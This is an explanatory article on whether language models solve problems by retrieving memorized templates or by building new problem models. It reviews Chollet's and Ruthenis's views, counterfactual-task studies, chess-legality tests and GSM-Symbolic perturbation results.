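# Telling memorized solution templates apart from newly built problem models in language models

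## The claim that language models retrieve templates instead of building models

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The best of these models can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how. The language model may find a template, which is a solution pattern it learned in training, fill in the particulars of the new problem and run the result. Or it may build a problem model, which is a representation of the objects, rules and goal of this one problem, then work inside that representation and correct it when it fails. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the choice between these two explanations a fundamental question about reasoning models.

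A template and a problem model can lead to the same answer, and on familiar problems they usually will. The dispute is about unfamiliar problems, so it depends on what the language model's training data contained and how the model could do anything new after training.

### Training, chain of thought and "in distribution"

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a web-sized collection of text through the network, which predicts the next token at each position. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. Nobody specifies which facts or methods the network should store. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argues in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that the network picks up millions of small text-processing programs as a by-product. After training,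 the parameters normally stay fixed, so what a user types doesn't change them.

Most reasoning models then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant method. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its basic form. The training set contains questions with known answers. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer, which a program extracts and compares with the known one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward. The method needs a checker that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and mathematics and code have good ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even in these fields, a crude checker can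 reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

During reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer earns 1 whether the model retrieved the solution or constructed it. A model that never reaches a right answer gets no reward to learn from, a problem that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* finds most severe in domains and styles of reasoning new to the model. Reinforcement learning therefore works mostly with solutions the model can already reach after pretraining.

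A reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, lets it compute for more steps than one pass through the network allows. Each pass has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed depth of computation, while many problems need a number of steps that nobody knows in advance. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back and continue from there. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as this kind of search, in which each step depends on the result of the last and the process stops when some condition holds. It cites a theoretical result that an idealized transformer (the standard architecture of language models) can carry out as many steps of any computation as it writes tokens. So a network with frozen weights could, in principle, build a problem model and revise it in text.

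The model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it does so. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts the chain of thought short at successive points and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. If the answer hardly changes, the written steps were not producing it. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the written steps produce them.

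A test is "in distribution" if it is like the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a small model learns to transform the letters APPL by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet (NCCY), then sending the first letter to the end (CCYN). A test on APPL is in distribution. A test on PALP uses the same letters in a new order, which the paper calls compositional. A test on APPY is out of distribution because Y was not in the string the model learned to transform.

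A problem is always out of distribution in some stated respect, and it matters which one. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates new samples of a known task from new tasks. For example, a new pair of numbers to add is a new sample, while an arithmetic operation that nobody has used before is a new task. It is hard to tell what counts as new for a model trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, and then adding typing errors. This method can't be used on a commercial model that has already been trained.

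### Chollet: fetching a program or assembling one

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave Chollet a school math problem. In a class of 30 students, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 11 students. Patel thought a model must reason to get this right, since it has to handle the fractions and chain several calculations together.

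Chollet answered that "reasoning" has two meanings. One is to pick a fitting program from a stock of memorized templates, put in the new values and run it. The other is to assemble a new program on the spot, from pieces of existing ones, when no template fits. He thought the second was far harder and that language models scarcely did it, relying instead on memorized templates.

Chollet's best example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places. He said that models of the time could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A model with the general algorithm would handle nine as easily as three, so this pattern suggests that the models had stored a few special cases. *Deep Learning with Python* adds an example from the early months of ChatGPT. When asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo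 of feathers is heavier, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, which is the correct answer to the well-known version with one kilo of each. Chollet's general rule is that a model's success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex it is.

*League of LLMs* (2025) reports a more advanced example of this. The question concerned a Dirichlet series, a sum whose nth term is a coefficient divided by n raised to a power s. Some famous Dirichlet series, including the Riemann zeta function, can be rewritten as a product with one factor for each prime number because their coefficients have a multiplicative structure. The series in the question lacked that structure, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tried to write it as a product anyway and got a wrong result. The paper counts similar mistakes in 22 of 280 responses, or 7.9%. This is decent evidence that models sometimes misapply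 a template. It doesn't show how the models reached their correct answers, because a well-chosen template and a sound problem model would look alike in those cases.

In Chollet's account, reasoning depends on memory. He told Patel that assembling a program takes building blocks, and that these come from memory. In the textbook he describes intelligence as collecting reusable abstractions and recombining them on the fly into a new model of the situation. His complaint was that language models could collect abstractions but couldn't recombine them in this way.

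Chollet later changed his mind about part of this, which people who cite the 2024 interview often leave out. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he had designed to resist memorization. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he restated his old view and then wrote that the o-series "fixes" the missing ability to recombine. He conjectured that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each of which works as a program in ordinary language, until it found one that suited the task. In January 2025 he wrote, in a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, that a system that passes the test shows "something that isn't pure memorized skill", though passing reveals little about how intelligent it is.

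A year later, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) took a middle position in *ARC Prize 2025*. They write that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, provided that the underlying model has a grounding in the broader domain. They hold that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. This position is much weaker than "memorize, fetch, apply", since it concerns how far from its training a language model can build new problem models.

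### Ruthenis: filling a shape with cutouts

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, looked at the same reasoning models and did not change position. In *A Bear Case*, a post from March 2025, Ruthenis suggests that a model can handle only problems whose solutions appear in its training data and problems very close to those, so its abilities are scattered across the space of all problems rather than forming a connected region with a short description. That would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, when any person who could do the first could do the second. On this view, models seem to generalize more than they do because people have a poor idea of what the training data contains.

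In an exchange of comments, Ruthenis argues that language models work from the top down, finding the stored problem closest to the one at hand and filling in details. On this account, they have improved by storing more problems, matching them more closely and filling in richer details, and a long chain of thought gives them time to search for a better fit. People can work from the bottom up. They may also start from a template, but they build a new abstract model of the problem and refine it until it matches.

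Ruthenis compares this with colouring in a shape bounded by a curve. One person fills it in with a pencil. Another has to cover it with paper cutouts (squares, triangles, discs) laid side by side. With enough cutouts, the collage can match the outline as closely as needed, and from a distance the two results look the same. But the pencil works for any outline from the start, while each more complicated outline requires a much bigger set of cutouts.

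Ruthenis concedes that a sufficiently rich set of templates would be as reliable as a person and would represent problems as accurately. Ruthenis objects that this approach takes a ruinous amount of resources, and guesses that this might stop progress at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The guess was wrong, because reasoning systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Chollet and colleagues record. But the argument about resources does not depend on that guess, and Ruthenis labeled the whole picture speculative.

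The weakness of relying on templates should show most clearly in long tasks. As work proceeds, the state of the problem becomes less like any stored template, and describing it requires combining more and more of them. *A Bear Case* argues that this is when language models lose track of the problem. Someone with a model of the problem would update it and continue.

Ruthenis's position looks weakest on reinforcement learning. A correspondent asked why training on mathematics problems would not teach bottom-up work, since such work helps solve them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this training identifies and reinforces effective reasoning patterns, and building a problem model is surely one. Ruthenis replied that the training just adds templates for reasoning itself, but was unsure why it could not do more. Ruthenis suggested that pretraining may make top-down habits too strong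 for the second stage, which uses less compute, to undo, or that the architecture might be at fault, but gave no evidence for either. Chollet, meanwhile, thought recombination began with the arrival of models trained this way.

### How general a template can be

The main objection to both accounts is that "template" is too broad a term. For the equation 3x + 5 = 2, a network might store only the answer, x = −1. It might store a pattern with slots for a, b and c, in which ax + b = c has the solution x = (c − b)/a. It might store a general procedure, such as undoing the operations one at a time from the outside in, which also solves 2(x + 4)/3 − 1 = 5. Or it might combine procedures by turning a story about ages into equations, solving them, and rejecting any solution that gives a negative age.

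Each of these covers vastly more problems than the one before. Chollet regards the move from a stored answer to a pattern with slots as memorization at a higher level. But if that step is only one of degree, it is hard to see which later step is not. At the top of the scale, the two accounts start to overlap, because both may involve the same pieces. If a network stored a particular combination of them in training, it has a long template, but if it combines them while it works on the problem, it is doing what Chollet calls program synthesis. The two cases differ in when the combining happened and in whether the network can change the combination after it goes wrong.

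Patel pressed this point for much of the interview, and Chollet conceded some of it. He agreed that pattern matching and reasoning lie on a spectrum and that people are never at either end. They discussed grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, learns to handle examples it has never seen. Chollet described this as memorization plus a pressure towards simpler solutions. Patel suggested that this was another name for generalization, and Chollet agreed that it leads to generalization. He also agreed that a network with limited room must compress, and so expresses each new program using pieces of old ones. Nwadike and colleagues draw the line differently, classifying grokking as "comprehension", by which they mean learned associations that survive rewording, and reserving "reasoning" for a search whose length depends on the problem.

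A reader of Ruthenis's post objected that models presumably learn more general templates as well as more of them. Experiments in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) support this. Models were trained on simple rules in which tokens play certain roles. In some of the training data, particular tokens always had the same role, so a model could succeed by remembering which token went where. The test reversed these assignments. Models trained with this fixed pairing and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models trained with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the pairing had been. More varied data had led them to learn the rule instead of the special cases. The task is far simpler than a research problem, but the result is a direct counterexample to the idea that more training only gives models more templates, not more general ones.

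Other work suggests that retrieving templates and building models are hard to separate even in principle. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced which parts of a network carry out a general rule and which reproduce memorized wrong answers, and found that the general-rule parts appeared to be a subset of the memorization parts. The network memorized by building on its general machinery. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) draws a parallel with English vocabulary. A model of the vocabulary could store every word whole or store only roots and endings, but the model that fits the data best splits words into parts while keeping frequent chunks whole. The paper concludes that memorizing and generalizing are nearly always both present, in differing degrees.

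Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, is sceptical of language models, but in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* he says they can get surprisingly far just by combining what they have learned when they have all of recorded human knowledge to draw on. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in Rust. Some people called it a clean-room implementation because the model had no access to compiler source code while writing it. Howard thinks this misunderstands how language models work. A model can have read any amount of compiler code in training, even if it has no access to that code later.

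The objection weakens the claim but does not refute it. Chollet replied to Patel that the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so no stock of skills amounts to the ability to acquire new ones. His reply and Ruthenis's still apply if the difference is one of degree rather than kind, because both depend on quantities that could be measured. Chollet's depends on how far a problem can lie from the training data before the model fails, and Ruthenis's on how much extra data or computation each further step requires.

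### What a right answer is worth

Most reports of AI progress give scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly treat such a score as the ability itself, so a model that does well on mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this does not follow, because models may reach the same answer to the same question in different ways. A model that has seen three school-mathematics questions of a certain type may well need some reasoning to answer the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may need only pattern completion.

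Suppose someone assigns even odds to the hypothesis that a language model solved a problem by building a problem model and the hypothesis that it retrieved a template. Suppose also that it would pass an ordinary test with probability 0.9 if it built a problem model, and with probability 0.8 if it retrieved a template, the latter being high because the test resembles much of the training data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. After a pass, the odds are 0.9 to 0.8, so the probability of model-building has risen only from 50% to 53%.

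If the testers then screen the problems for novelty, and this cuts the chance of passing by retrieval to 0.2, the odds after a pass are 0.9 to 0.2 in favor of model-building, a probability of 82%. The model's performance is the same as before, so the increase comes entirely from making the test harder to pass by retrieval.

The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real tests. Many passes do not make up for poor screening. Even if ten passes on the unscreened test were independent evidence, they would raise the probability of model-building to only about 76%, less than a single pass on the screened test would. They would not be independent, because a template that solves one problem of a type will tend to solve the rest. On the unscreened test, a failure is more informative than a pass, since one failure lowers the probability of model-building to 33%.

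The figure of 0.2 is the weak point because it depends on how general the templates are, and a defender of retrieval can always make them more general after seeing the result. If retrieval could have produced any answer, no answer is evidence against it. The calculation is only worth doing when both sides commit to their probabilities beforehand.

### What each account predicts

Committing to a prediction before a test requires specifying which version of the retrieval claim is being tested, because a model with narrow templates should behave quite differently from one with general templates.

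| Test | Narrow templates | General templates | Problem model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with one rule changed | The answer that the old rule would give | Right, if the procedure has a slot for that rule | Right, perhaps after more work |
| The same puzzle, made larger | A sharp drop beyond the sizes seen in training | Right, until slips in execution pile up | Right, until slips in execution pile up |
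| Rules that nobody has seen before | Failure, often by importing the rules of something similar | Success where known procedures combine to fit | Early mistakes, then improvement as evidence comes in |

Changing a rule is a good way to detect narrow templates, because they then give a predictable wrong answer. In base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, 27 + 35 is 63. A model that answers 62 has run the ordinary base-10 procedure. But a right answer does not rule out a memorized general procedure that takes the base as an input, since many textbooks teach one.

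A larger puzzle can expose a stored solution of limited length, but it is a poor way to tell a problem model from a general procedure. Both should keep working as the puzzle grows, and both will eventually fail if each step has some chance of error. A comment under *A Bear Case* describes a similar limit in reasoning. The commenter had expected reasoning models to find one compact algorithm that would let them think productively for any length of time, but instead saw a fixed "reasoning horizon" that each new model only extended. Either a growing stock of templates or a falling error rate could produce that pattern, so the horizon alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

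Tests with unseen rules come closest to distinguishing a problem model from even very general templates, provided they record more than the final score. A solver that has built a model of an unfamiliar game can predict what a move will do before trying it. When the prediction fails, it changes the part of the model that was wrong and keeps the rest. A solver that matches templates can drop one and try the next, but a failed move gives it no particular reason to repair one rule and leave the others alone.

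## Changing the rules of a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned rule changes like the switch to base 9 into a general method. They took tasks that language models did well, changed one condition that people usually take for granted, and called the result a counterfactual task.

### How the method works

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function of an input x and a world w, the set of conditions the task assumes. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. An ordinary benchmark varies x and keeps w at its usual setting. A counterfactual variant changes w, so the general procedure stays the same but the right answers are different.

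The sum 27 + 62 has different answers in base 10 and base 9. In base 10 the columns give 9 and 8, so the answer is 89. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Anyone who knows how carrying works only has to change the number at which a column carries. A model that has only stored base-10 sums will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because that base has no digit 9.

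The comparison is fair only if the new task is about as hard as the old one, so Wu and colleagues used short sums and bases fairly close to ten. The model must also have understood the new rule. If it overlooked the words "base 9", it would answer 89 even if it had a general procedure for addition. Each task therefore comes with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, the check asks for the next whole number. In base 9, 28 is followed by 30, so a model that answers 29 has not understood the rule.

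### What happened to the models of 2023

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The table gives some results for GPT-4, the best of the four, when prompted to think step by step.

| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output, in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
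| Placing objects on a map, with the compass turned by 90 degrees | 98.0% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Logic puzzles, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is worse than it looks because half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. Misunderstanding the new rules can't explain most of these drops. In base 9, GPT-4 missed a tenth of the comprehension questions but more than 60% of the sums. The other three models' results are harder to interpret because they got fewer than 10% of the base-9 sums right but also did much worse on the comprehension questions (Claude 1.3 answered only 47.5% correctly).

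GPT-4's accuracy on sums in different bases seems to depend more on how often a base appears in text than on how close it is to ten. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, against 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Base 9 sums do have slightly more digits on average, as Wu and colleagues concede, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern across bases. Base 16 had the highest score of the four, even though it needs six extra digit symbols. Similarly, GPT-4 did better with a popular alternative guitar tuning than with rarer ones.

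One of their arguments for memorization is weaker. When the sums grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell less in base 10 because the model had memorized its answers. But a procedure that sometimes makes an error in a column would produce similar base-9 figures. If it gets two columns right 38.6% of the time, it should get four right 14.9% of the time. And if a procedure rarely makes errors, its accuracy will fall slowly even without stored answers.

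Wu and colleagues think reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum. On most tasks the models beat chance under the changed rule, and a model that did well on the usual version tended to do well on the altered one.

### The quarrel over shuffled alphabets

People also struggle with unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues tested no human participants, but assumed that people would be slower but would succeed given enough time. Researchers in a dispute about analogies did collect data on how people handle such rules.

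The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that GPT-3 beat the average student at letter-string analogies. In a typical problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must work out what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with its successor. Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that the internet is full of alphabetical sequences. They gave GPT-3 and human participants a shuffled alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t n, and asked them to solve analogies using the new order. In this alphabet, b f z t becomes b f z n. GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

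Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People's accuracy barely changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. This addresses the concern that altered alphabets are also harder for people, but only for simple problems. On harder problems, people also did badly, and the contrast with the models mostly disappeared.

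Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, where they attributed the models' errors to trouble with counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, they argued, a model must work out each letter's position in the list, and language models are known to count badly. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being prompted to do so, it wrote programs that turned letters into positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of the human participants. Its mistakes also resembled people's, with 46% following a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of human mistakes in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell.

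Lewis and Mitchell answered that a person can see that n follows t in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is its sixth letter. Their comprehension check supports this, since GPT-4 gave the correct next letter every time it was asked, including for letters that had moved. GPT-4 could therefore supply the only fact about the alphabet that the simple problems required, but it often failed to use that fact to solve them.

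The experiment with code doesn't settle the question, because it changed more than the model's ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought. The writing may have helped as much as the counting did. The same limit applies to the results on the other side, because Lewis and Mitchell also tested models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

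Lewis and Mitchell's best evidence comes from a different puzzle, which involves no counting. A grid of digits follows a pattern, and one cell, normally the bottom right, is blank. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it correctly said where the blank was in nine out of nine cases. People's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, so the new version was no harder for them.

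### Translating the task back

GPT-4 avoided working with the changed rule by turning the shuffled letters into numbers, which made the problem a familiar one. The same method works for arithmetic in base 9, where numbers can be converted to base 10, added, and converted back. For example, 27 and 62 in base 9 are 25 and 56 in base 10. Their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9.

If a model gets the right answer by translating the problem into its familiar form and then translating the result back, this rules out a stored table of sums and requires some grasp of how the new rule relates to the old one. But the model still does most of the solving with the old procedure. A general template with a conversion step at each end would work as well as a problem model, so a correct answer reached by translation is little evidence of which one the model used.

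Wu and colleagues point out that a model could solve an absurd logic puzzle about headphones by swapping "headphones" back to "dogs" and recalling the original, which might explain why the logic scores held up so well. To block a similar shortcut in a drawing task, where the model had to write code for an upside-down or rotated object, they banned the commands that rotate a finished picture.

A better control is a rule that has no simple translation, and the altered Python nearly meets this standard. Subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets works for list indexing but breaks dictionary lookups, where the brackets hold a label instead of a position, so the model has to keep track of what each object is. GPT-4's score on that task fell by two thirds.

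### Changing the facts and keeping the logic

A more practical worry than base-9 arithmetic is that a model may reason well about companies and wars it has read about but badly about unfamiliar ones. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing a document's facts while preserving its logic. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions on each. They made ten fictitious versions of each article, with invented people, places, dates and quantities. Hand-checked rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original reported 9 injured and 5 dead for a total of 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up.

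All nine models did worse on the invented articles. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% over the whole benchmark. This drop is far smaller than GPT-4's in base 9, but the model still made 1.78 times as many errors.

Tighidet and colleagues also examined the wrong answers. A model that had skipped the document and recalled a stored answer would give the true fact about the original subject. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched that fact. So the simplest form of retrieval, in which the template is a single answer, explains very few of the failures.

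The rest of the loss may not have much to do with reasoning. Some questions only require the model to find a fact stated in the text. On these, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.8 points, compared with 8.0 on the reasoning questions, so unfamiliar names and numbers may just be harder for it to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, lost 7.8 points on reasoning and a statistically insignificant 3.1 on finding facts. Models can also answer questions about familiar articles from memory as well as by reading, which may raise their scores on the original version and account for some of the gap.

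### Unfamiliar chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, keep the rules of chess fixed and vary how much earlier games could help, so a model can't fail by misunderstanding a new rule. They collected 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. The most familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the middle group, they played ten random legal moves for each side and kept positions that weren't in the database. For the least familiar group, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

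Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Legality is a better measure than move quality, because a knight moves the same way in every position, while a strange position may also be a difficult one. The table shows how often the moves were illegal.

| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
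| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Models from other companies showed the same trend. At the lowest reasoning settings, the rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar openings to 51.6% with scattered pieces for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 2.2% to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's 72.0% includes replies that hit a length limit before giving a move, and without those the rate is 54.3%.

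Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models fail to apply the rules outside familiar settings. This seems right for the models that barely reason before answering, but data in the paper's appendix heavily qualify it for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Scattering pieces at random leaves the player to move in check 54% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the familiar openings, and a player in check has few legal moves. GPT-5 made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when it was in check and 0.9% of the time when it wasn't. It could therefore apply the rules to a random board almost perfectly unless it also had to notice and answer a threat to its king.

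The other models still often played illegal moves when they were not in check. For instance, GPT-4o did so in 32.7% of such positions in the middle group and 51.7% of those in the scattered group.

There is no human baseline for these positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice and expert players had to spot a double check on boards that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols. The players slowed down, but their error rate stayed below 1%. This suggests that people slow down to stay accurate when a display is unfamiliar, though the experiment changed the pieces' appearance, not their arrangement.

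### A strong habit or a missing ability

If people rely on extra time when habit fails them, a fair test should give models something similar. A model that fails on its first try may lack the general procedure, or it may have one that a stronger habit overrides. We should expect different results in these two cases, since a better prompt or more computation can overcome a habit.

The 2023 experiments already contain evidence for habit. Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4 worked examples of base-9 addition before asking for a new sum. One example raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 48.1%, four to 79.7%, and sixteen to 88.4%. In base 8, sixteen examples raised it to 99.9%. Wu and colleagues stress that the gains were levelling off with base 9 still below base 10. But the gains took at most sixteen examples, which don't alter the model's parameters, so GPT-4 either had most of the procedure already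 or assembled it from the examples, and a model that can only look up base-10 sums could do neither.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet and colleagues replaced varying shares of the names and numbers in an article with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half were invented and then partly recovered, so the models did better on a wholly fictitious article than on a half-true one. This hints at interference from remembered facts, because the recovery is hard to explain if the models' only problem is coping with new material.

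Repeated attempts are another way to tell whether a model lacks a procedure or has it but uses it unreliably. If it has the procedure, some attempts should succeed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ widely in how many problems they solved within 32 attempts. So first-attempt accuracy under a changed rule can't separate the two cases.

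Reasoning gives models a form of extra time, and in chess it helped a great deal. On boards with scattered pieces, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did little better than GPT-4o, but moderate reasoning cut its illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4%. It wrote about 17,000 tokens per move on those boards, five times as many as in familiar openings. Pleiss and colleagues point out that each thousand tokens produced a smaller percentage improvement on the scattered boards, and suggest that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorization. This inference is doubtful because returns usually diminish as token use rises, and the model used far more tokens on those boards. In absolute terms, reasoning improved its play most there.

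Reasoning did less to close the smaller gap in *MemoReason*. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the OpenAI model above, lost 3.10 points on the fictitious articles at low reasoning effort and 4.36 at high effort. The difference between these two losses was not statistically significant.

Reasoning models also fail dramatically on some tests, but not all of these failures bear on changed rules. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, report that OpenAI's o3-mini's score fell from 86.6% to 17.0% on a harder set of pattern puzzles. The harder set had longer inputs, a wider range of values and simulated errors of perception, so the comparison doesn't meet Wu and colleagues' requirement of equal difficulty.

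## Editing the details of known test problems

Most tests for memorization leave the rules of the world unchanged and edit a particular problem, which is called a perturbation. Benchmark questions are often published online with their solutions, so a language model's training data may have included them, but it is unlikely to have included a version that a researcher wrote afterwards. If the model does worse on the new version, it may have been relying on its memory of the original. The strength of this evidence depends on what the edit changed.

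### One puzzle, four edits

In an old puzzle, a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night, and the solver must find the day it gets out. The answer is the eighth day, which the snail begins at 7 metres and ends at the top. The tenth day is a tempting answer because the snail gains 1 metre every 24 hours. The stock method is to subtract one day's climb from the depth, divide by the net daily gain and add one, which gives (10 − 3)/1 + 1 = 8.

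| Edit | New version | Right answer | Likely answer from a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | A frog in a 15-metre well climbs 5 metres and slips 3 | Day 6 | Day 8 if only the answer is stored, day 6 if the method is |
| An irrelevant sentence | The well is also 2 metres wide | Day 8 | Day 8, or a wrong number that uses the width |
| A condition that defeats the usual method | Each night the snail loses half the height it has reached | Never | Day 6, from treating the loss as a fixed 1.5 metres |
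| The trick removed | The snail climbs 3 metres by day and another 2 by night | The end of the second night | Day 8 |

In the third version, the snail's evening heights start at 3, 4.5 and 5.25 metres and approach 6 without reaching it. The stock method includes no check for this, so a solver has to notice that the daily gain is no longer fixed. Changing only the numbers is a much weaker test, because a stored method with slots for depth, climb and slip still gives the right answer.

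### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind used GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into forms with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each form 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Many small models did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1%, and Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

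Even in 2024, this did not describe the strongest models well. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the variants, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored higher on the variants (94.5%) than on the originals (93.0%).

The drops in the weaker models are also less certain than they look, because there were only 100 original questions. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 originals right, so its standard error is 3.2 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%. Its score on the variants, 82.1%, falls inside that interval. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues make this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede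 that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions and don't think extensive statistical testing would add much.

Ivanova and her colleagues also noticed that the new numbers could accidentally make a question harder. One original question is about 62 toys, but the form made from it allows only totals between 100 and 500, and larger sums leave more room for slips. From separate tests of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original ones and 82.1% with the form's numbers. That is a loss of 4.5 points with no change in the reasoning, compared with the model's overall drop of 5.9. This estimate comes from one question, and the same calculation for Llama-3-8B gives a loss of only 0.8 points.

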